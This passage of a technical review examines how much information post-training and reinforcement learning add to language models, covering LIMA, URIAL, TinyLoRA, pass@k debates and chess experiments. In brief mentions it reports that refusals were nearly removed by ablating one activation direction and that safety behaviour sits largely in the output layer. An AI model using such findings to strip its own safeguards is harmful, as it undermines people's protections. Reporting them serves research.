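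The few changed tokens had a large effect. The team let the base model write solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed strongly. For the less heavily changed version, about 38 replacements per solution raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. When the trained model wrote the solutions, replacing about 29 tokens with the base model's choices lowered accuracy to 8%. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

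Training can change many of the weights even when it changes the probabilities only slightly. An earlier study reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own models but traced it to 16-bit rounding, which discards very small updates. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

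## How much information does post-training add?

OpenAI argued that post-training couldn't teach GPT-3 much, citing how little compute and data the process used. A more direct measure of the information added is the length of the message that someone who already has the base model's weights would need to turn it into one that does a given task. For some tasks, that message fits in a few hundred bytes.

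### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the paper's word for post-training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already continue a question with a helpful answer, among other continuations, and post-training only makes it produce the helpful one.

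To test the hypothesis, the researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on just 1,000 examples, mostly well-rated posts from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and answers they wrote themselves. The examples came to about 750,000 tokens, or 280 kilobytes at 3 bits per token. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples.

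Supporters also point out how few weights fine-tuning needs to change. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single column and B a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Such adapters usually amount to less than 1% of a model's weights (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*).

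Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, changed no weights at all. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's question. The text describes a helpful assistant and gives three example answers in the style of ChatGPT. OpenAI's models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The averages were:

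| Base model | Base model with a plain template | Base model with URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Lin and colleagues also had Llama 2 7B Chat write answers and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the large differences were in words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", which set the tone or structure of an answer, while words with factual content usually matched. The researchers say that coding, maths and agents may still need training, and they don't claim that a prompt can always replace it.

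### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that these tests mainly reward style. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples per task and scored them on benchmarks. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, for instance, 16 times as many examples would double the score.

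Their clearest comparison used Llama 3 8B and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model solved 14.7% of the problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 maths examples instead. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. This considerably weakens the evidence from preference tests, including URIAL's scores.

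Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors fell little after the first 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification", but they acknowledge that fewer reasoning errors could mean either that the model learned to reason better or that it learned to use an existing skill more reliably.

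Another of their results gives some support to the second reading. They wrote 100 questions about news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's stated training cutoff. The base model answered 8 correctly. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained nothing about those events, it answered 32 correctly. Some of the answers must have been guessable or already in the weights, so the model improved by making better use of information it already had.

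In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of post-training from the rest. They defined the superficial part as whatever a model can gain by adjusting only its output layer, which turns the final activations into token scores. Safety behaviour was largely superficial in this sense. On one test, extra training on ordinary instructions had raised Llama 2 7B Chat's share of harmful answers from 0% to 20%, and adding back the extracted output-layer adjustment reduced it to 5%. On maths problems, however, adjusting the output layer captured only part of the benefit of post-training. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Lambert, the Olmo 3 developer, makes an objection similar to that of Raghavendra and colleagues: if the base model already had the ability, a little training should be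 enough to reach its best score, but often it isn't.

Much of this dispute depends on what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. A model that solves 15% of problems after one kind of training and 47% after another had some relevant ability to begin with, but the hypothesis provides no way to measure how much.

### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace those words with a length in bits. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model's weights θ, as

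C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can read θ

This extends Kolmogorov complexity from the shortest program that prints a given string to the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a long program from scratch but only a short one if the program can use the model's weights. They plot the best score they can reach at each program length, without setting a cut-off for "short" or for a good score.

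Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the paper builds three kinds of program and measures them. The first kind contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and puts before every question. The second contains training examples compressed with the model's own predictions. It unpacks these examples and trains the model on them batch by batch, much like the prequential code. The third contains a finished LoRA adapter. Prompts tended to give the best results among very short programs, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest.

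Left to themselves, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. These are some of the results with programs added:

| Base model and task | Length of program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kB) | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B, following precise instructions | 25 million bits (3.1 MB) | 68.5% |
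| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) | 58.4% |

The Python script for a prompt program takes up 3,704 bits by itself. If the 4,358-bit (545-byte) program was a prompt program, as is likely at this length, its compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits, or 80 bytes.

The last row needs the opposite correction. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, which take up nearly 50 billion bits at 16 bits each, so this program almost certainly stores a new value for every weight. But the researchers estimate that the training set that produced those values is only about 30 million bits. A program that contained the training set and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. The 50 billion bits therefore reflect how the program was written more than how much SmolLM3 had to learn.

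These results partly support both sides of the dispute. A few hundred bytes produced most of Olmo 3 32B's improvement, which supports the hypothesis. But the critics are right that the last few points take much more information. The step from 72.2% to 78.4% took over 250 times as many bits, and longer programs hardly improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that the output-layer method of Chen and colleagues gave longer programs and lower scores than the other methods they tested, so its failure on maths is weak evidence that maths needs a lot of new information.

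They then repeated the measurements on post-trained models. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little to the score. They interpret this to mean that post-training reduces the number of additional bits needed to reach the ability, because the weights now contain bits that the base model needed from outside.

Post-training may not account for the whole drop. The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and for the instruction test. The base checkpoints also appear to come from before mid-training, which added another 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3. The measured lengths are only upper bounds, since someone may find a shorter program. They also leave out Python's software libraries, including the code that runs the network. That seems reasonable for comparing programs that all use the same libraries,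 but the absolute lengths depend partly on that choice.

A short program for one task also doesn't imply that post-training as a whole adds little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the Olmo 3 family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens. Even if those tokens were very predictable, at half a bit each, they would contain 2.8 gigabytes of information, nearly as much as a 7-billion-weight model could store at 3.6 bits per weight. The model surely kept much less, but these experiments don't measure how much.

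### Training 13 numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, an adapter that can have as few as one trainable weight. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million.

It starts by splitting each weight matrix into its strongest directions with a standard technique, singular value decomposition. This gives matrices U, Σ and V, which stay frozen. TinyLoRA then changes the original matrix to

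W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The P matrices are small, random and also frozen, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. These control how the network recombines directions that already matter in W. All the matrices in the network can share these numbers. Thirteen numbers at two bytes each make an update of 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on GSM8K, using GRPO for some runs and SFT for others. GRPO raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 numbers and to 95% with 120. SFT raised it to only 83% and 84% with the same two sizes. They argue that SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of an example solution, including arbitrary choices of wording that 13 numbers cannot store, while GRPO only has to make the model's own correct solutions more likely.

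The size of the gain depends on the baseline, which isn't settled. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, a figure taken from another team's evaluation. Against that baseline, 91% is an improvement of under 3 points, and the SFT runs lowered the model's score. Differences in prompting or scoring could explain the gap between 76% and 88.2%.

These runs used GRPO to train the model on harder maths problems, which give a better idea of what the small updates can do. The table shows percentages, and the average covers six benchmarks.

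| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC 2023 contest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the average gain from training every weight, and training 196 gave 87%. The first and last rows again come from the other team, so small differences in testing may affect these shares.

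The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the 26 bytes measure a late adjustment to an assistant rather than the full change from a base model to an assistant. The result also depends on the model family, as Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, and barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would leave less to learn.

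Small adapters don't always work. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of at most 1.5 billion weights with reinforcement learning for up to 24 hours on a single GPU. Rank-8 adapters consistently produced little improvement. With rank-256 adapters, DeepScaleR's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, but two other models got worse at maths. Khan and colleagues think the small adapters lacked capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the 13-number result, because a rank-8 adapter on all layers of a 1.5-billion-weight model has about 9 million trainable weights. The short training, sometimes under 300 training steps, is a more likely cause. Model size may matter too, because Morris and colleagues found that tiny updates helped only their larger models.

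### How much rewards supply and adapters can hold

If an automatic check marks a sampled answer only as right or wrong, the result supplies at most one bit about the task. The GSM8K run sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes over the data, for a total of 90,000 answers. The rewards could therefore supply at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

The real amount was smaller, because a reward carries a full bit only if right and wrong answers are equally likely. It carries at most 0.8 bits at 76% accuracy and at most 0.44 bits at 91%, so a model gets less information from the same problems as it improves.

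By the same arithmetic, the accuracy rewards for the roughly 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero wrote in training supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. That is at most one bit for every 127,000 of its weights, yet it was enough for a large improvement in maths. An SFT example supplies far more information than a single reward. At 3 bits per token, an average LIMA example contains about 2,250 bits, though many of them concern wording unrelated to the task.

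An ordinary adapter can store much more information than the rewards supply. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise random strings, following the method used earlier for whole networks. On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 3.95 when they trained every weight. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million trainable weights, so at 2 bits each it could hold 10 megabytes, some 900 times the most that the GSM8K rewards could supply.

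An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored as much arbitrary data as one on a pretrained network, once training could also adjust the overall scale of the output. Pretraining reduces the information needed to specify useful behaviour, but it doesn't increase the amount of arbitrary data an adapter can store.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much of that room SFT and GRPO use. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with each method, to about the same accuracy. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples with SFT, and about 57 with GRPO. They then hid random codes in the training set of another task. With SFT, the adapter stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. With GRPO, it stored none. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, the model wrote 1,536 answers during GRPO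 training, and at most 10 of them matched the code. It never produced a correct eight-digit code, so it was never rewarded for one.

The contrast between SFT and GRPO matters in practice because an adapter trained with SFT on private records may reveal some of them. But the evidence comes from one small model and two artificial tasks, and GRPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, which may explain part of the difference. The addition test also showed that GRPO can store what the model already tends to write.

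Tan and colleagues connect their result to a 2025 study by Sagnik Mukherjee and others, which found that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation that 16-bit rounding hides the smallest changes casts doubt on that finding. Even if the finding holds, the number of weights that change is a poor measure of information. If 5% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model changed in no particular pattern, just recording which ones changed would take about 250 megabytes. TinyLoRA, by contrast, spreads only 26 bytes of information across every matrix it adapts.

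### Why a short message can matter so much

Post-training can add little information and still make much of what a model learned in pretraining easier to use. Similarly, a 32-byte key can unlock a terabyte of encrypted files, even though nearly all the information is already on the disk. The files are unusable without the key, though, while even a crude prompt gets some information out of a pretrained model.

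A small change to a network also acts every time the network runs. The instruction "Answer in French" is only 16 characters long but affects almost every word of every answer. Morris and colleagues suggest that their 13 numbers work similarly, by making the model write longer solutions, which helps on many maths problems. Refusals can also depend on a small change. Du and colleagues almost eliminated them in a Llama model by removing a single direction from its activations.

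A message's length also doesn't measure how much work it took to find. The 26-byte update took 90,000 sampled solutions, counting only one training run. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately leave this search out of their measure. Both the length and the search effort matter to someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, because a short program that brings out a dangerous ability is easy to share once one person has found it.

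A short message also doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The rules for column addition fit in a few hundred bytes, and a person who learns them can do sums they couldn't do before. To rule out this kind of learning in a language model, researchers would need to know how long the program would be without the pretrained weights, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say is too difficult to estimate. School maths problems written in ordinary English surely require a long program from scratch, so most of what Olmo 3 needed for them must have come from pretraining. But if a model picks up a narrow trick during reinforcement learning, we can't tell from the bit count whether the trick is new.

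## Does reinforcement learning give the model abilities it lacked?

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning (RL) has taught a model something new by giving it many attempts at the same problems before and after training, then comparing which problems it solves at least once.

Researchers disagree about whether RL with checkable rewards gives a model new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it makes a model find correct answers more reliably but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. They write that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and others, 2025) and *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Lifan Yuan and others, 2025) argue that RL can also produce solutions the starting model would practically never reach.

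### Counting many attempts

Both sides rely on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% |

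The measure's main weakness, shown in the second row, is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME maths contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. Random guessing would score about 23% with 256 attempts per problem and 64% with 1,024. A model can often rule out most of the thousand answers, so its guesses could do better.

RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, while its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

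### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in almost all their tests. They compared base and RL-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models, with up to 32 billion weights, on six sets of maths problems. The RL versions scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Tests on programming and on maths problems with pictures gave similar results, although most of those runs started from models that had already been through some post-training.

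They also tracked their own training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The pattern also held for code, where a program must pass all its tests to count as correct, which is nearly impossible by guessing. For school maths, the researchers read the correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of its 25. The same check on AIME covered only seven problems for the base model and six for the RL model, so it is weaker evidence about the hardest questions.

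Their evidence that the base model could have written the RL model's solutions is weaker. They measured the base model's perplexity on those solutions, which is its average loss per token expressed as a number of equally likely choices. The perplexity was low, similar to that of the base model's more typical answers. But the test covered only two AIME problems, and a few improbable tokens barely change an average over thousands. Suppose a 5,000-token solution contains ten tokens that the base model gives a probability of 1% each and the RL model gives nearly 100%. Those ten tokens raise the perplexity by less than 1%, but they make the solution 10²⁰ times less probable. The base model may still reach the same answer by another route, so pass@k is the better test.

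By contrast, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current RL doesn't. They leave open whether a model trained with RL for much longer would eventually overtake its base model.

Some claims that RL adds new abilities are based on tests with too few attempts per problem. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), RL versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights stayed clearly ahead of their base models at up to 16 attempts per problem (k = 16), which the paper takes as a sign of new reasoning patterns. But a test that stops at k = 16 can't rule out that the base models would catch up with more attempts, such as k = 200.

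### Why training can lose rare solutions

The ideal solution to the RLHF objective only reweights answers by their reward, so it never makes a solvable problem harder. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) therefore looks for the cause of the shrinkage in the small number of answers sampled during actual training.

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers, there is a 92.3% chance that all eight are wrong, in which case the problem contributes no signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights and making the model's answers less varied. The model may stop producing the rare correct solution before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

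Zhou tried a simple remedy with Qwen2.5-7B, sampling eight answers from the base model for each training problem. If none was correct, training skipped the usual update for that problem and instead penalised the model for moving away from the base model's answers. Over three training runs, this beat ordinary GRPO on both pass@1 and coverage at large k. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) report higher pass@256 at similar accuracy from a method that favours weights whose reward drops little under small disturbances. These results suggest that some of the lost coverage is avoidable because it comes from how researchers run RL.

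*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) claims to prove that part of the loss is unavoidable. The proof treats a model as a mixture of fixed solution strategies that it uses across all problems, so training can only change how often the model uses each one.

Suppose two problems can be solved only with algebra and a third only by drawing a diagram, and that the right strategy always works. A model that uses algebra 60% of the time and diagrams 40% has a pass@1 of 53%. If RL changes the mix to 80% and 20%, pass@1 rises to 60%, but the model solves the diagram problem less often, so pass@3 falls from 89% to 82%.

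The theorem rests on two assumptions, both of which hold in this example. Each strategy must be the only one that solves some of the problems, so any shift between strategies makes at least one problem harder to solve. For the base model to have the higher pass@k at large k, the problems it solves least often must also depend only on strategies that do worse than average overall. Liu gives counterexamples showing that the result can fail when either assumption is dropped. For example, if one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem, using it more often raises pass@1 without making any problem harder to solve.

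Liu also checked the theorem on thousands of artificial cases, which support the mathematics but can't show that language models meet the assumptions. More importantly, Liu's model of training fixes the set of strategies from the start, so the paper's conclusion that RL "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" can't settle whether RL creates new strategies.

### A few changed tokens

Other comparisons support the Qwen team's finding that RL changes only a few token choices. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of base and RL-trained Qwen models on 500 maths problems. The two models in a pair ranked different tokens first at only 1–4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The RL model's choice was typically the base model's second choice. The paper's table shows it falling outside the base model's top five at 0.01% to 0.12%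 of positions, although the text describes it as always in the top five.

They then let the base model write and substituted the RL model's token wherever the two disagreed. This necessarily reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly, because both models always chose their most probable token, so the corrected text was the RL model's own answer. In a more informative control, they instead inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens, and accuracy was no better than the base model's.

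Akgül and colleagues call the effect "sparse policy selection" because RL chooses among options the base model already has. They also used 100 problems to train a LoRA adapter, with under 0.5% of the model's weights, to imitate the RL model, and it matched the RL model's accuracy. TinyLoRA, which trained only 13 numbers, was earlier evidence that a very small change can be enough.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger version of the substitution test. They removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training data, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They also built a hybrid that uses the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differ and samples from the base model everywhere else.

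| What wrote the answer | pass@1 on AIME (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, using the base model's top token where the two models disagree | 14.7 |
| Base model, with the RL model's token where they disagree | 18.4 |
| RL model | 19.3 |

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the RL model and recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% range of 77% to 109%. Those tokens also affected what the base model wrote next, and answers grew from about 3,250 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the RL model's.

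The RL model usually began "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, though that share is probably imprecise, since forcing "Alright, I" gave a pass@1 of only 11.6%. Later substitutions added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own top token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the RL model's particular choices rather than from less random sampling.

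The RL model also writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, typically before checking a step. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce this behavior in the base model with fixed rules. When they forced it to write "Wait" each time it started a new section after a formula, its score fell to 4.5%. They also examined the hybrid's successes on 19 problems that the base model had failed 16 times each. In those successes, three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Wait" made up under 3%.

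### Is it only sharpening?

If RL only sharpened the base model's probabilities, the same improvement should be possible without training. Power sampling tries this by drawing whole answers in proportion to their base-model probability raised to a power, here 4. An answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. There are too many possible answers to list, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and accepts or rejects each change.

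Earlier work had reported that power sampling came close to GRPO on easier maths problems. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on such problems, it raised the 4-billion-weight model's score only from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. Some of the failure may come from the sampler rather than the idea of sharpening, since the share of answers that didn't reach a conclusion within the 8,192-token limit rose from 12% to 22%.

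The hybrid also did better than the RL model when both had many attempts:

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@64 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up with the RL model at k = 256, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid kept most of the RL model's accuracy and more of the base model's variety. It led both models at k = 256, but only its lead over the RL model is statistically significant. The researchers graded only final answers, so guesses may account for some of the successes at large k. The hybrid also has to run both models for every token.

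This result weakens the claim that improving accuracy must reduce coverage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that RL created solutions the base model could never write. The RL model had learned which token to choose at the points that mattered, and the simpler methods they tried couldn't supply that knowledge.

### The chess experiments

With ordinary language models, researchers rarely know what the pretraining text contained and can't easily judge each step of an answer. Shen, Li and colleagues avoided both problems in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) by using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on games people had played online. The models read and wrote moves using a vocabulary of only 81 tokens.

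For SFT, the researchers sampled several possible continuations of a position from a pretrained model, merged them into a tree of moves, and wrote out its branches one after another. The model learned to produce such a tree before choosing a move. The researchers then used GRPO for RL on chess puzzles, giving the model a reward of 1 if it found every move in the solution and 0 otherwise.

To separate the effects of pretraining and RL, they ran RL from 36 starting points, covering four model sizes and different amounts of pretraining. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, a model's pretraining loss predicted its pass@1 after RL very well. The rank correlation between lower loss and higher scores rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of RL increased. Models that had read more games also improved faster during RL. The researchers combined these results in a formula:

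score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g(weights, pretraining tokens) × (log C − log C₀)

C is the compute used for RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the expected score at C₀, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The formula is meant for the middle of training, before scores level off. It implies that the best share of compute to spend on RL grows with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million.

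RL raised pass@1 throughout, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. To find out why, Shen and colleagues measured the probability a model gave each legal move, averaged over 128 samples of its written reasoning. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it more often took a correct move that had been outside the model's top three, with a probability below 5%, and raised it into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured.

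On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves but left the correct one unlikely. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the most likely, although a wrong move also kept a substantial share of the probability.

These changes varied a great deal from position to position, so uniform sharpening doesn't describe them well. By one of the paper's measures, raising all the SFT model's probabilities to the same power, chosen for the best fit, accounted for only 17% of the difference between the SFT and RL models.

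The paper calls the promoted moves "nearly absent" before RL, but that is too strong for a threshold of 5%, since a move with a probability of 4% turns up about once in 25 attempts. A solution that needs three such moves is much rarer, with a probability of about 1 in 16,000, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly miss it. Improving single moves could therefore let the model find a solution that it would almost never have completed before RL. The figures on individual moves don't show how often this happened, and the flat pass@16 scores suggest that any such gains were offset by losses elsewhere.

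*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), a separate chess study, also found that the outcome of RL depends heavily on the training before it. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight language model on several kinds of chess data. Measurements of the model after SFT, including how often it made things up, helped predict its strength after RL. Training it to name the best move directly gave the strongest play, but after RL its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Training it on sequences of several moves gave comparable strength and more faithful reasoning.

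Outside chess, Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-weight language model on text rich in maths, saved it at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and put each copy through SFT and RL. The copies with lower pretraining loss again tended to score better after RL. Shen and colleagues report only pass@1 for this experiment, so the results don't show whether RL extended the range of problems the models could solve.

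### Longer training and combined skills

*ProRL* trains a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps to test whether short training runs explain the earlier results. The training covers maths, code, science and logic puzzles, with periodic resets of the reference model used in the KL penalty. The paper reports that the RL model beat its starting model across a range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak. This is the most direct challenge to the claim that the base model sets the limit. But the starting model was already a small reasoning model fine-tuned on R1's answers, and it may have had little exposure to some of the puzzles, so longer training isn't the only difference from the earlier tests.

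Yuan and others used an artificial task to control what the model knew beforehand. They taught it a set of invented functions that transform strings, then used RL on problems that combined two of them. For example, if one function reverses a word and another doubles each letter, applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc". The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including ones with more than two functions. SFT on the same kind of problem didn't produce this result. The model already knew the individual functions from earlier training, so RL added the ability to combine them.

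According to Akgül and colleagues, another controlled study, by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025), found that RL produced real gains only on problems that were difficult for the model but not yet beyond its ability. That fits how GRPO learns, and it helps explain why researchers have reached different conclusions from different experiments. RL has little room to improve results on a test made up of problems the base model can already solve with enough attempts. If the model never solves the problems it is trained on, RL has no successful attempts to reinforce.

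### When wrong rewards also help

A rise in scores after RL doesn't prove that the model learned from correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and others found that random or deliberately wrong rewards also improved the maths scores of some Qwen models, but did little for most models from other families. One of their explanations is that GRPO's limit on each update can favour behaviour the model was already likely to produce, even when the rewards are random. For Qwen's maths models, that behaviour included writing code to work through problems, which tended to give better answers.

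Mingqi Wu and others replied in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen2.5 had probably seen many of the benchmark's problems during pretraining, so almost any training might help it recall the answers. They found that only correct rewards reliably improved performance on newly generated arithmetic problems.

Both explanations could be partly right. The effect of "Alright" shows that a cue with no information about the answer can help a Qwen model on AIME. Either way, experiments that use only Qwen models and older maths benchmarks are weak evidence about what RL does in general. Much of the evidence for sharpening also comes from Qwen models.

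### When does a model have an ability?

Part of this dispute is about what "ability" means. If RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 attempts to one in two, one researcher may say that the model gained an ability and another that it already had the ability, even if they agree on every measurement.

The sharpening claim becomes trivial if any nonzero probability of success counts as an ability, because even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem and reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is a reasonable standard, but it ties the claim to a particular number of attempts.

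The finding that RL picks from the base model's top few tokens also doesn't settle whether RL adds abilities. A weak chess player might consider the best move in nearly every position and still lose every game, because much of the skill lies in choosing. If a solution depends on 30 choices among five options each, there are about 10²¹ possible paths. A model that has learned to take the right ones can solve problems that the base model can't solve reliably, even if every choice was already among the base model's top options.

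This question is clearer if we ask how often a model solves a given problem and how many attempts the user can make. With a reliable checker and 1,000 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time is nearly as useful as one that succeeds half the time, though it takes more computation. Without a checker, the second model is much more useful, because the user can't tell which answers are right.

The remaining factual disagreement is narrower. Researchers disagree about whether RL lets a model solve problems that its starting model fails even with a large, fixed number of attempts, and whether it gains more of these problems than it loses. In the short runs on maths and code that Yue and colleagues examined, models usually lost more problems than they gained. The experiments with longer training and combined skills suggest that real gains are possible, at least on tasks where the model already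 has the component skills.

### From small models to the frontier

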